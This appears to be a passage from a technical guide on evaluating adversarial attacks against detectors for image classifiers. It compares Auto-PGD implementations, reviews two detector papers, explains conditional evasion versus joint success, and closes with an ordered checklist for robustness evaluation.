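|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_1$ | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% | One start or five |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | Loss |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% | Loss |

In the first row, the version with more restarts did much worse. Auto-PGD works at one budget at a time, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. With five starts, the attack used up its 2,000 passes before the search reached small budgets. The restarts would probably have helped if computation were unlimited, so the worse result comes from the extra passes they used and not from a fault in the method.

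On ImageNet, the logit-ratio loss, which is AdvLib's default, worked far better than the cross-entropy loss used in the original code. But the logit-ratio loss was the weaker choice on both detectors tested by Pintor and colleagues, so neither loss is a safe default for a new detector.

Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. A crash is easy to notice, but a default setting that weakens an attack is not, so a paper that reports "Auto-PGD" should name the library and its version and give the loss, the number of steps and the number of starts. AttackBench covers only attacks on image classifiers, so a high score does not mean that an implementation will work well against a detector. None of the implementations scored 100%, which is a good reason to combine the results of several attacks.

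### The layer-inconsistency detector

The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* looks for sudden changes between a classifier's layers. One part uses small networks to reconstruct the inner layers' outputs from the last layer's features, and gives a high score if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The other part applies learned transformations to the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the inner features. The detector combines the two scores after adjusting each to its normal range on clean images.

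The paper reports three attacks at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the table, the threshold rejects 5% of clean images.

| Attack | What it targets | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | Classifier and detector | 33.7% |
| PGD on a weighted sum, three weights | Classifier and detector | 20.7% to 23.4% |
| SimBA, 1,000 queries | Classifier only | 97.6% |

The weighted-sum attack did better than orthogonal PGD here by at least ten points, so orthogonal PGD is not always the stronger attack. The weighted-sum attack used an approximate gradient for the step that adjusts the scores, because that step has no useful derivative.

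The paper presents SimBA, a search that needs no gradients, as a check for gradient masking, but SimBA queries only the classifier's outputs. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, and the detector caught nearly all of the images. This shows that the detector works against an attacker who ignores it. To check whether the detector masks gradients, the search would have to include the detector's score in its objective.

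In a more useful experiment for that purpose, the researchers attacked one part of the detector at a time and tested the results on the combined score, with a threshold that rejects half of clean images. Robust accuracy was 72.1% and 73.1% under these two attacks, compared with 68.5% when they attacked the combined score directly. If combining the two parts had badly masked the gradient, one of the simpler targets would probably have given a stronger attack. The experiment is less informative about masking inside the separate parts.

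The weighted-sum figures are averages over five runs. With the largest weight, robust accuracy averaged 20.7%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the attack succeeded much more often in some runs than in others. An attacker could keep the best image from all five runs, all three weights and orthogonal PGD, which could lower the accuracy further but not raise it. The paper lists restart strategies and stronger query attacks as future work.

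The researchers also paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, which raised robust accuracy under the weighted attack to between 93.3% and 93.6% at the same budget and threshold. The orthogonal PGD and SimBA results in the table are for the ordinary classifier, so they do not support this higher figure. Because its reported accuracy is so high, the combined system most needs testing with a planted example and an unlimited budget.

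### Conditional and joint evasion

The same paper separates two measures of an attacker's success. *Conditional evasion* is the share of misclassified images that the detector accepts. *Joint success* is the share of all attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Both count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Two made-up attacks on 100 such images illustrate the difference.

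| Attack | Misclassified | Misclassified and accepted | Conditional evasion | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

Attack A looks better at evading the detector, but attack B gets more wrong answers through the system. Robust accuracy is 100% minus joint success, so it is 70% under A and 50% under B. A paper that reports only a detection rate could wrongly rank A as the stronger attack. This risk is especially important for weighted attacks, because a heavy weight on the detector can produce many images that the detector accepts but few that the classifier gets wrong.

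Reporting the two parts separately also helps the evaluator find out why an attack failed. If the attack rarely fools the classifier, the problem may be the weight or the classifier's loss. If it always fools the classifier but the detector catches every image, the evaluator should examine the gradient from the detector.

### Transferring a detector to another classifier

*GraphRectify*, from October 2026, describes a way to keep using a detector after replacing its classifier. The detector takes features from several of the classifier's layers and treats the similarities between them as a graph. For a new classifier, the method freezes the detector and trains small modules to translate the new features into a form the detector can use.

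The adversarial examples for training come from PGD, which always starts from the unchanged image and maximises the classifier's cross-entropy loss but does not target the detector. The final evaluation uses four attacks that target both the classifier and the detector, on three datasets, three pairs of networks and five amounts of training data, with three random seeds. Overall, GraphRectify has a higher AUC than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier, though training from scratch remains competitive when data are very scarce.

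This breadth helps show whether transferring a detector is better than retraining it. It is less informative about worst-case robustness, because an average over attacks can hide the most harmful one. AUCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.43 average 0.80, but an attacker would choose the attack that lowers the AUC to 0.43 or lower. Repeating an experiment with three seeds shows how stable the comparison is, but it does not replace restarting the attack against the same trained detector.

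A weak attack could also distort the comparison between the two methods. The transferred detector contains extra modules that the retrained one lacks, which could make its gradients harder for an attack to follow. Running the planted-example test on both detectors would show whether the attacks were equally effective against them.

### An order for the checks

An evaluator can save a lot of computation by running the quickest checks first, for example by testing whether every gradient is zero before trying 1,000 restarts.

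1. **Check the scores and gradients.** Submit the same images several times to see whether the scores are random. Then look for zero, missing or unstable gradients. With 60 images instead of ten, a fault that affects 5% of images will appear at least once about 95% of the time.
2. **Check the objective.** Confirm on a few attacked images that a better loss really means a wrong label and a lower chance of rejection. Try at least two losses, and compare a weighted sum with selective and orthogonal PGD.
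3. **Plant an adversarial example.** Run both the regular and the inverted test, and measure how often random sampling succeeds. If the attack fails, repair it before measuring the detector's robustness.
4. **Tune a single run.** Adjust the step size and add steps until the last ones bring almost no improvement. Check every image along the path against the whole system.
5. **Measure the restart gap.** Use the tuned attack for both the fixed start and the random starts. A gap measured earlier could reflect short runs or a bad step size.
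6. **Vary the budget.** Look for any rise in robust accuracy as the budget grows, and continue to the full range of pixel values. Once this check is complete, carry successes from smaller budgets over to larger ones for the final figures.
7. **Try other kinds of attack.** Run a gradient-free search that includes the detector's score, and test images made against similar systems. If either breaks images that PGD missed, return to the second step.
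8. **Combine the results.** Check the saved images with a separate script that measures their distance from the originals and applies the real threshold. For each photograph, count any valid success from any attack.
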